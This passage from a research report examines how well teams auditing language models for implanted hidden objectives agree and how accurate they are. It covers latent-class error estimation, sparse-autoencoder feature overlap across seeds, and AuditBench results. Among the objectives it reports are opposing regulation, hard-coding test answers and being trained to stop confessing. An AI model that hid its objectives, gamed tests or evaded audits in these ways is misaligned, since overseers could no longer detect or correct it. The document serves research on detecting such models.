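The example assumes that separate dictionaries lack features independently, which favors using them. Teams that change only the seed might gain much less. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second of these judges raised the effective number by just 0.11. This evidence comes from judges rather than dictionaries, but it would still be rash to treat a new seed as an independent check. A team that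 used a different kind of tool, or no tool that reads activations, would probably provide a better check.

A reference dictionary therefore helps show why teams disagree, but it is much less useful for finding out whether they are right. A study could do both by having each team audit some targets with the reference dictionary and others with tools it chooses itself.

### Estimating error rates when nobody knows the truth

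Developers mostly want audits of models whose true state is unknown. Treating one auditor's verdicts as correct, such as the developer's own, would bias the estimated error rates of the other auditors. Walter and Irwig's review describes the same problem in medicine, where assuming that a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

Latent-class estimation treats the true state of each model as unknown, so no team has to be chosen as the standard. It estimates the error rates that best explain the whole pattern of verdicts. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for patient records, where several doctors might record different answers and no true answer was available.

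For audits, the calculation would start with a guess about each model, such as the majority verdict. It would use these guesses to estimate each team's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and then use the rates to work out a new probability for each model:

$$P(\text{objective}\mid\text{verdicts})\propto \pi\prod_j P(\text{team } j\text{'s verdict}\mid\text{objective})$$

Here π is the share of models that have an objective. A matching formula gives the probability that a model has no objective, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. The calculation repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

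The probability calculated from the teams' error rates can contradict the majority verdict. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example that is easy to adapt to audits. Suppose 20% of models have an objective. Two teams flag a model, one with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the other with a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. A third team, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, clears it. The probability that the model has an objective is then 11%.

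With only two teams, one set of models isn't enough to estimate the teams' error rates. The verdicts give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: two hit rates, two false-alarm rates and the share of models with an objective. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solves this problem by using two populations with different rates of the disease. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are six numbers and six unknowns.

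Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in a separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

The method would be much harder to apply to audits. Two sets of models with different shares of hidden objectives would probably also differ in how developers trained them, and AuditBench's hit rates varied greatly with the training method. The method also can't establish that teams do better than chance, because every solution has an opposite one that fits the verdicts equally well, in which the flagged models are the ones with no hidden objectives. Someone has to use outside knowledge to rule that one out.

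The method's most serious weakness is that it assumes the teams' errors are independent. For example, suppose two teams each have the rates used earlier, an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and audit two sets of models in which 5% and 50% have a hidden objective. If the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the method estimates a hit rate of 92%, a false-alarm rate of 4%, and an 11% share of hidden objectives in the set where the true share is 5%. If the teams share every error, they never disagree, and the method estimates a 100% hit rate and a 0% false-alarm rate for both.

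More elaborate versions allow for some dependence between errors. The FDA cautions that these models can fit the same results equally well but give very different error rates, and it recommends reporting the range. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method and an accuracy-weighted vote recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the judges lost through shared errors.

A check would have to include some of the models on which the teams agree. A developer could instead ask a third team to settle only the split verdicts, but this would leave wrong agreements in place. Medical researchers have tried this, and the FDA advises against it for that reason. In the example with 5% hidden objectives, two teams agree on the wrong verdict for about 1% of models if they are independent, and for about 6% with a correlation of 0.56.

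It would also need a source of correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for measuring both accuracy and shared mistakes. In audits, the obvious examples are implanted and benign models, which an organiser could mix in with the real ones without telling the teams.

### Whether implanted objectives resemble natural ones

Trusted examples are useful only if they are about as hard to audit as real cases. Implanted objectives may be easier, because researchers usually create them with brief training on one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 33 models with implanted facts, preferences or other behaviours, along with the original version of each, on unrelated web text. They then averaged the differences between each pair's activations over the first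 five tokens.

Those differences revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers added them to the activations of a model that had learned false facts about baking, it answered a request for a joke with cake recipes. An agent that could see such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. A model whose objective developed gradually may have no such traces for auditors to use.

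Models with implanted behaviours can also confess too readily. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the ones trained on synthetic documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some techniques that elicited incriminating statements from their saboteur models would fail on more realistic ones.

Researchers can make test models more realistic. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces that Minder and colleagues found, although the model sometimes learned the objective less well as a result. Training against confession reduced the confession rate in AuditBench to between 1% and 2%. Sheshadri and colleagues argue for testing tools on models made in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind is most like a future frontier model.

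Some evidence also comes from real models. Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a target model, and it found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. It also found behaviours in the Claude 4 models that nobody had deliberately implanted, including a tendency for some conversations to drift into spiritual themes. So the agent can find more than the traces of artificial training, but nobody can count the natural behaviours it missed.

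Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make hit rates too low. Only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models checked in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* clearly showed their documented behaviour. If the other six lacked it entirely, an auditor who described every model perfectly would score 54%.

Models with implanted objectives are still the only source of hit rates, and they are most informative when teams do badly, because a team that can't find an objective with obvious traces is unlikely to find a subtler one. Good results call for more caution. On AuditBench's hardest group of models, the average hit rate was 22%. If natural objectives are that hard to find and the false-alarm rate is still 10%, two independent clean verdicts lower the probability of a hidden objective only from 5% to 3.8%, and two independent flags raise it only to 21%.

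## Feature overlap between independently trained dictionaries

Published figures for the overlap between SAE dictionaries trained independently on the same target model range from about 3% to more than 90%. This range reflects both real differences between dictionaries and differences in how researchers count matches.

### How to compute overlap

The calculation usually starts from the decoder directions. The program divides each direction by its length, so that only where it points matters, and then takes the cosine between every direction in dictionary A and every direction in dictionary B:

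$$C_{ij}=\frac{a_i\cdot b_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means two features point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.7 to about 46 degrees.

Next, the program pairs the features. Under nearest-neighbour matching, each feature in A gets whichever feature in B has the highest cosine with it, so several features in A can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once and looks for the pairing with the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing without trying every possibility. Finally, the program counts the pairs that reach a threshold θ:

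$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,\pi(i)}\ge\theta\right]$$

Here *F* is the number of features in A, π(*i*) is the partner of feature *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if the cosine reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each activation has three numbers and each dictionary has three features. The table gives the directions before normalisation and the cosines between them.

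| | B1 = (4, 3, 0) | B2 = (0, 3, 4) | B3 = (0, 4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| A2 = (2, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 = (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | −0.60 |

With nearest-neighbour matching and a similarity threshold of 0.7, all three features in A have a match in B, so the overlap is 100%. Matching from B to A gives an overlap of only 67%, because the closest feature to B3 is A1, with a similarity of 0.64.

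One-to-one matching also gives 67%. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2 but can pair with only one of them. The highest total similarity, 2.24, comes from pairing A1 with B3, A2 with B1 and A3 with B2, and only the last two pairs reach 0.7. At a threshold of 0.9, nearest-neighbour matching from A finds one match, but one-to-one matching finds none because the pairing with the highest total excludes the pair at 0.96.

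Real dictionaries are less sensitive to this choice. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, about 98% of the features with a match under either method had one under both. Chance matches are also much rarer than in three dimensions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random and found that no pair of features then reached 0.7. The rotation keeps the dictionary's internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary.

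Some researchers report an average instead of a share. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose the mean correlation coefficient, a measure from the study of mixed signals. For two dictionaries of the same size *F*, it is

$$MCC=\frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|C_{i,\pi(i)}\right|$$

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In the example above it is 2.24/3, or 0.75. Despite its name, it averages cosines, and it ignores their sign. That is slightly odd for SAEs, whose feature activations are never negative, because two features that point in opposite directions always push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

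An average cosine similarity can't be converted into a share of matching features. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that 80% of the pairs are identical and the rest are perpendicular. At a threshold of 0.9, the overlap would be 0% in the first case and 80% in the second.

### What researchers have measured

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) made seed dependence a prominent problem. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder and decoder directions separately and called a feature shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven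 more SAEs on Pythia, on average about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature comes back. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

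On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so two of these dictionaries can be expected to share about 75% of their features. Few features were close to this average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9 on SAEs for Pythia 70M. The overlap rose throughout training and reached 0.198 when training stopped at 200 million activations.

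| Study | Model | Features | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,000 | the same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7, averaged over 95 runs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
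| Li | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | decoder cosine above 0.9 | 20% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | mean cosine, no threshold | 0.80 |

### Why these figures can't be compared directly

Besides using different models, the two studies used different matching rules, dictionary sizes and training runs, each of which can change the result by a large amount. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 has more reproducible features than Llama.

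The same two dictionaries can show high or low agreement depending on the matching rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 83% of features, but only 29% also had encoder and decoder cosine similarities above 0.7. The looser rule can accept poor matches. In another of the paper's comparisons, it paired a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

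The number of features active at once also strongly affects overlap. Many recent SAEs use the TopK design, which fixes this number at *k*. Lim and colleagues kept the model, dictionary size and training data the same and changed only *k*. The share of features with a match in both other runs was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256, most features were almost never active. Counting only those in regular use raises the figure from 3% to 16%, so a report also needs to state which features it counts.

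Larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features, as Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia 160M. They also mention earlier studies of GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries of a different design, in which over 90% of features were shared. The number of shared features can still rise as the proportion falls. For example, 90% of 1,000 features would be 900, while 50% of 30,000 would be 15,000.

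Longer training increases the overlap between runs. Excluding features that matched in only one of the two other runs, Lim and colleagues found that 15% of features matched in both after 50 million training tokens and 76% did after a billion. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

Runs with different seeds can also share a starting point, which can raise their overlap. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports a retraining check on SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that takes images and text. The second run used a different seed and data order, and 84% of its features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature with the same number in the first run. Independent runs number their features in unrelated orders, so these two almost certainly started from the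 same dictionary. In Li's study, two runs with the same random starting point but different data orders had a final overlap of 0.300, compared with 0.198 for runs with different starting points.

Independent teams would usually differ in more than the seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries more alike. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) came closer to the conditions of two separate teams in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of features matched at 0.7. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so the range may not hold for chat models.

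Even the ranking of SAE designs by consistency changes between studies. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs they tested, and more consistent than the older design that penalises activations. Paulo and Belrose found the older design more consistent. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, with 81% of its features stable against 52% for TopK at about the same number of active features. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency and scored it by the average cosine. Their version of the older design had many rarely active features, which lowered its average.

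### Different directions for the same region

To test their explanation that each run divides the same region of activation space differently, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the regions that features cover instead of the features themselves. In each run, the unstable features were spread over about 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the region covered by unstable features in one run also closely approximated that region in other runs. However, a region with 60% of the dimensions is still large, so knowing that a feature lies in it does not narrow down the feature's location very much.

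They also built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many other directions describe the plane just as well.

A real model could contain such regions because some concepts vary continuously. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), an SAE can represent such a concept with a small group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover one stretch. Two dictionaries could divide the circle at different points without either being wrong.

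If dictionaries differ mainly in this way, adding together features from one should rebuild the features of the other. Li tried this on the Pythia 70M dictionaries, aiming for a cosine of 0.9 with each decoder direction. A single feature from the other dictionary was enough for 20% of directions, another 51% needed a combination of 2 to 32 features, and no combination worked for the remaining 29%. For the encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active, no combination worked for 76%. So the explanation seems to cover many of the differences between decoders but far fewer of the differences in when features are active.

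Another result does not fit the explanation well. Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear. They had expected these features to be less stable, because an SAE has more ways to divide a crowded region. Crowding predicted stability better than any other single statistic they tried. In pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was in the more crowded region 82% of the time.

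Crowding might only have made accidental matches more likely, since a crowded region will often contain some direction within 46 degrees of a given feature. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation across tokens was 0.90 for the matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best matches, so the matches appear to be real. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their artificial case shows how unstable features can arise, not that all of them arise this way.

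### What the unstable features do

Unstable features have little individual effect on a model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18% against 0.44%). Removing the stable features still worsened both the predictions and the reconstruction far more.

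Unstable features also tend to respond to surface patterns in text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Song and colleagues likewise found that rare features are less consistent, with matched pairs having an average cosine similarity of 0.51 among the rarest features and 0.96 among the most common.

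However, some unmatched features are specific and easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A feature like this matters very little on average because it is rarely relevant, and the same could be true of a feature for a hidden objective that only certain prompts trigger.

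### Matching features by what they do

Two features can point in nearly the same direction but be active at different times, so removing one has a different effect from removing the other. Cosines between decoder directions don't measure this difference. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing features directly, in the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into lists of numbers.

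The test begins with an ordinary one-to-one match between two SAEs trained on the same layer. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from the activations at that layer, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded the change in the output. Li then did the same with the matched feature from the other SAE. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the output error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

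with both sums over the same set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. A second change in the right direction but only half as large would just pass.

Li tested three settings, each with five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs.

| Setting | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
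|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 79% | 70% |

In two controls, no pair passed. One matched features to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training, and the other shuffled the matches among properly trained features. A third control used SAEs trained on random numbers with the same overall statistics as the activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. Li chose the bound of 0.25, but the order of the three settings did not depend on it. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 7.5% of pairs passed with a bound of 0.1 and 16% with a bound of 0.5.

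Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 did. The geometry partly explains this. If the two features' contributions are compared at the layer itself, before the rest of the encoder runs, the error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how closely the two features' activations follow each other, and *r* is the ratio of their strengths. Even if the features are always active together, so that ρ is 1, a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of at least 0.51. The cosine would have to be about 0.87 or higher to bring the error down to 0.25. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore too lenient for anyone who wants to substitute one feature for the other.

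The error at the layer can also substitute for the full test, and it takes less compute to measure. It mispredicted the full test's result for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. A rule based only on encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for up to 3.4%, and its best threshold for decoder cosines was 0.96. However, one pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, because the later layers amplified a small difference.

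Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 poorly matched pairs, of which at most 11 passed with such a combination. Two dictionaries can therefore cover the same region without allowing the same edits. The SAEs were small and were trained on 4,000 images, and nobody has published the same test on the kind of language model that auditors investigate.

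### Whether consistency should be a goal

Researchers disagree about what low overlap implies. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of the features a model really uses. One of their reasons is that dictionaries trained from different seeds seemed to diverge as they grew. On this view, a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one.

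Song and colleagues think the field has given up on consistency too early, and want researchers to treat it as a standard test of any SAE. Labelling features takes a lot of work, and the labels are wasted if the next training run finds different features. Matched features with more similar directions also seem to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of two matched features' labels from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.12 averaged 1.7.

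They also point to a theorem under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features. It requires perfect reconstruction, enough varied data, and a dictionary in which no two different combinations of *k* features produce the same activation. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly. The main TopK SAEs on GPT-2, for example, left about 11% of the variation in activations unexplained.

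By contrast, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) argues that tuning can never remove the variation between runs of SAEs trained with a penalty on activations, because nothing in the training objective enforces the property that would make the features unique. But the penalised SAEs on GPT-2 were the most stable that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, with under 1% of features unstable. The lack of a mathematical guarantee is evidently a poor guide to how much dictionaries will differ in practice.

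Peng and colleagues argue that models may have a single true set of features. In their theory, a model builds its activations from a very large set of basic features, and an SAE too small to hold them all learns the most common ones first. Features from a small dictionary should then reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 features. This is good evidence for a shared core of features, but it doesn't establish that the rare features, which account for most of the disagreement, would also become consistent across large enough dictionaries.

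Low consistency also doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary is poor. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data built from only 80. The dictionaries had a mean cosine of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other. Because the SAEs had more features than the data required, they could represent the same true feature in several acceptable ways, and different runs produced different ones.

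An SAE's reconstruction quality can level off long before its features stabilize. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained on 25 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million, but only 17% of the features in one such SAE closely matched the larger run's. An auditor who needs only a good reconstruction could reasonably ignore this difference, but for audits that report a particular feature as active, Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, goes further and recommends reporting stability across seeds for every SAE, alongside its reconstruction error.

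Comparing features across independently trained dictionaries can reveal failures that automatic label scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic labels could still score well.

Raising consistency can make SAEs less accurate at reconstructing activations. The penalised SAEs on GPT-2 were more stable than TopK ones but explained 83% of the variation in activations instead of 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this loss by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and briefly training the resulting dictionary. The method requires training several SAEs instead of one, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

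Dictionaries can also be highly consistent simply because every run started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains the good matches another group had found between dictionaries from neighbouring layers.

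## Whether shared features lead to shared verdicts

Two dictionaries for the same target model may share 3% or 90% of their features, but the overlap matters to an audit only if it changes the verdict. The table gives invented examples of the four possible cases. In each example, two teams audit the AuditBench model that opposes AI regulation.

| | Same verdict | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
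| Same features | Both teams see a feature for AI regulation and report that the model opposes regulation | Both teams see the feature, but one takes it for ordinary knowledge of policy and reports nothing |
| Different features | One team sees a feature for AI regulation, the other sees one for criticism of governments, and both report that the model opposes regulation | One team sees a feature for AI regulation and reports opposition to it, while the other sees one for flattery and reports sycophancy |

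Teams that share a dictionary may still see different features, because different prompts activate different ones. Overlap between two dictionaries therefore shows only what the teams could have found. The features each team relied on bear more directly on its verdict, but studies of overlap rarely record how much those features overlap.

### The same features, with and without the same verdict

On this model, only half of the 16 AuditBench runs with the SAE tool found the hidden behaviour, though all had much the same features. Of the 120 possible pairs of runs, both runs found the behaviour in 28, both missed it in 28, and only one found it in the other 64. The two runs therefore had the same result in only 47% of pairs.

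Without the SAE tool, 88% of pairs agreed, always because both runs missed the behaviour. Giving every run the same useful evidence lowered agreement because only some runs used it. This result comes from a single target, which the researchers picked out because the tool made a difference there, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a tool-to-agent gap. They ran each tool on each target without an agent and had a language model judge whether the output would identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often did not make the agent more successful.

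One cause was that agents underused some tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, which has the target continue a passage outside the chat format, the agent never called it. The technique reliably exposed several behaviours in models trained on synthetic documents when a helper model wrote many passages automatically, but agents that had to write the passages themselves found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents that could supply the opening words of an answer often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

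Noise was another cause. The SAE tool starts with 50 features at every token of 50 prompts. At 20 tokens per prompt, that would be 50,000 entries before filtering, and the agent doesn't know in advance which ones matter. Some noise led agents away from methods that would have worked. On models trained on documents and then by imitation, compared with agents that had chat alone, agents with Petri transcripts did 5 percentage points worse and those with honesty steering did 11 points worse.

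Agents also failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis, as with the model that hard-codes answers to test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with it, given all the things a model might be hiding. Teams might therefore resolve some split verdicts with little effort by having the team that found nothing test the other team's hypothesis, once both have recorded their own verdicts.

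The gap produces disagreement only when some auditors overcome it and others don't, because teams that all overlook a feature reach the same verdict. Two successful SAE runs may also have relied more on chatting with the target model than on the shared features. No experiment there compared runs that used the same dictionary against runs that used different ones.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

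Human teams can also reach different conclusions from similar evidence. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 research teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. All but one team had published work with this kind of scan. Each team had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each predicting activity in a particular brain region. No two teams used the same series of analysis steps.

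For one hypothesis, 84% of teams said yes, and for three others only 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes. On average, 20% of teams gave the minority answer. These shares imply that two teams picked at random would agree on about 70% of answers, and that Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.26. On the five hypotheses that divided teams most, two teams would agree only 53% to 66% of the time.

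Each team also submitted the brain maps behind its answers. A map gives a number for every small cube of the brain, called a voxel, showing how strongly activity there followed some aspect of the task. The average correlation between two teams' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis. Within the largest cluster of similar maps it was higher, at 0.44 to 0.85, yet teams in that cluster still gave opposite answers. For the first hypothesis, the researchers sorted the maps into three clusters, in which 38%, 29% and 14% of teams said yes, so a team's cluster did not determine its answer.

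The researchers suspected that teams were using different statistical thresholds or drawing the brain regions differently. They reanalysed every team's map with one threshold and one definition of each region, but the answers still varied about as much. This is probably because two maps can correlate highly over the whole brain and still differ in the small region that a hypothesis is about. Feature overlap has the same weakness, because it averages over thousands of features while a verdict may depend on three or four.

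Agreement between the maps also depended on how the researchers counted it. After each team applied its own threshold, two maps typically agreed on 93% to 99% of voxels, because most voxels were inactive in both. Of the voxels active for at least one team, typically 0% to 6% were active for both. Raw agreement and positive agreement differ in the same way when flags are rare.

Comparing the maps revealed mistakes that would have been hard to see from the answers alone. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams' maps were roughly the reverse of the main group's. Four of these teams had used statistical models that mixed the effect of a possible gain with general activity during the task. Most of the seven answered no to the first hypothesis, as did most teams overall, so their answers gave little sign of a problem.

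A combined analysis of all the maps supported four of the hypotheses, but a majority of teams had said yes to only one of those four. The majority may still have been right about the other three, since nobody knows the true answers. But the difference suggests that audit teams should keep and share their intermediate results, because a vote discards evidence that was too weak for any one team to report.

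About half of the teams started from a standard, preprocessed version of the scans, which is a little like auditors starting from a shared feature dictionary. The researchers found no significant effect of this choice on how often teams said yes, but that test didn't measure whether teams with the same starting point agreed more with each other. The brain-imaging teams also had an easier task than auditors in one respect, because they were given hypotheses to test. Auditors have to think of their own, which AuditBench's agents often failed to do.

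### Different features, the same verdict

An objective can leave several traces in a model. A model that flatters its graders might have one feature for praise, another for grading instructions and a third for errors in reward models. Two teams could each notice a different feature, question the model about it and arrive at the same correct description of the objective, even though they relied on no features in common.

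Teams can also reach the same verdict when their dictionaries divide one region of activation space differently. In a simple made-up case, each of two dictionaries has four perpendicular features that cover the same four-dimensional region. The features of dictionary A point along the axes, and those of dictionary B are

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

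Every cosine between a feature in A and a feature in B is 0.5 or −0.5, so the overlap at the usual threshold of 0.7 is zero. If the objective lies along A's first axis, a team with dictionary A sees one strong feature, while a team with dictionary B sees four features, each half as strong, that sum to the same direction. The second team can still find the objective, but it has to notice what the four features have in common. A tool that lists only the strongest features at each token might omit all four.

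Teams can reach the same verdict without using a dictionary. On the model that opposes AI regulation, a run with activation oracles and a run with the black-box tool that supplies opening words would both find the behaviour 82% of the time, compared with 23% for two SAE runs with the same features. These figures compare different kinds of tool, so they don't show what happens when two teams use different dictionaries.

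In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) come closer to testing that. They trained small networks to solve six equations from physics, such as those for heat flow and shock waves, with three networks from different seeds for each equation. They then trained three SAEs from different seeds on each network. SAE dictionaries for the same network barely matched, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35 after one-to-one matching and only 1.5% of features reaching 0.7.

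The researchers also looked for features that tracked a physical quantity, such as the steepness of a temperature curve. They removed each such feature's contribution from the network and measured how concentrated the change in output was, using the smallest share of the space-time grid that held 80% of the change. The average was 32%, compared with 59% for directions found by principal component analysis, an older method. They report that this concentration was stable even though the dictionaries were not, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of any one dictionary.

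Their design doesn't support that conclusion, because the two results come from varying different seeds. The researchers measured the poor match between features across SAEs trained on one network, but they measured the stability of the effects across different networks, and their published procedure uses only the first SAE for each. They therefore don't report whether a second SAE for the same network would give the same effect. They also say that the spread between networks was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those larger figures probably include differences between physical quantities, so readers can't check the claim from the table.

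Even a stable average would be weak evidence that two dictionaries lead to the same finding, because two features can each affect a small area without affecting the same one. Removing similarly active features that did not track the quantity also gave much the same concentration, with an average difference of 0.03. Patil and colleagues have already trained the other SAEs, so they could repeat the removals with all three dictionaries for each network and compare where the output changes.

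### What fingerprint examiners mark and what they decide

Researchers have recorded both the details that fingerprint examiners mark and the decisions they reach. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with one from a known person, marks the points where ridges end or split, called minutiae, and decides whether both prints came from the same finger. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, gave each of 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints from a set of 320, so about 12 examiners worked on each pair. The researchers chose many borderline pairs, which made disagreement more common than in ordinary casework.

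They then tested how well the number of matching minutiae predicted whether an examiner would identify the finger. The results below are for pairs of prints that came from the same finger, excluding cases in which an examiner wrongly concluded that they came from different fingers.

| What the prediction uses | Share of decisions predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicting an identification) | 38–40% |
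| The examiner's own count of matching minutiae | 6.0% |
| The median count from all examiners | 13.6% |
| Another examiner's count | 20.4% |
| Another examiner's decision | 20.5% |
| Another examiner's count and decision | 20.0% |

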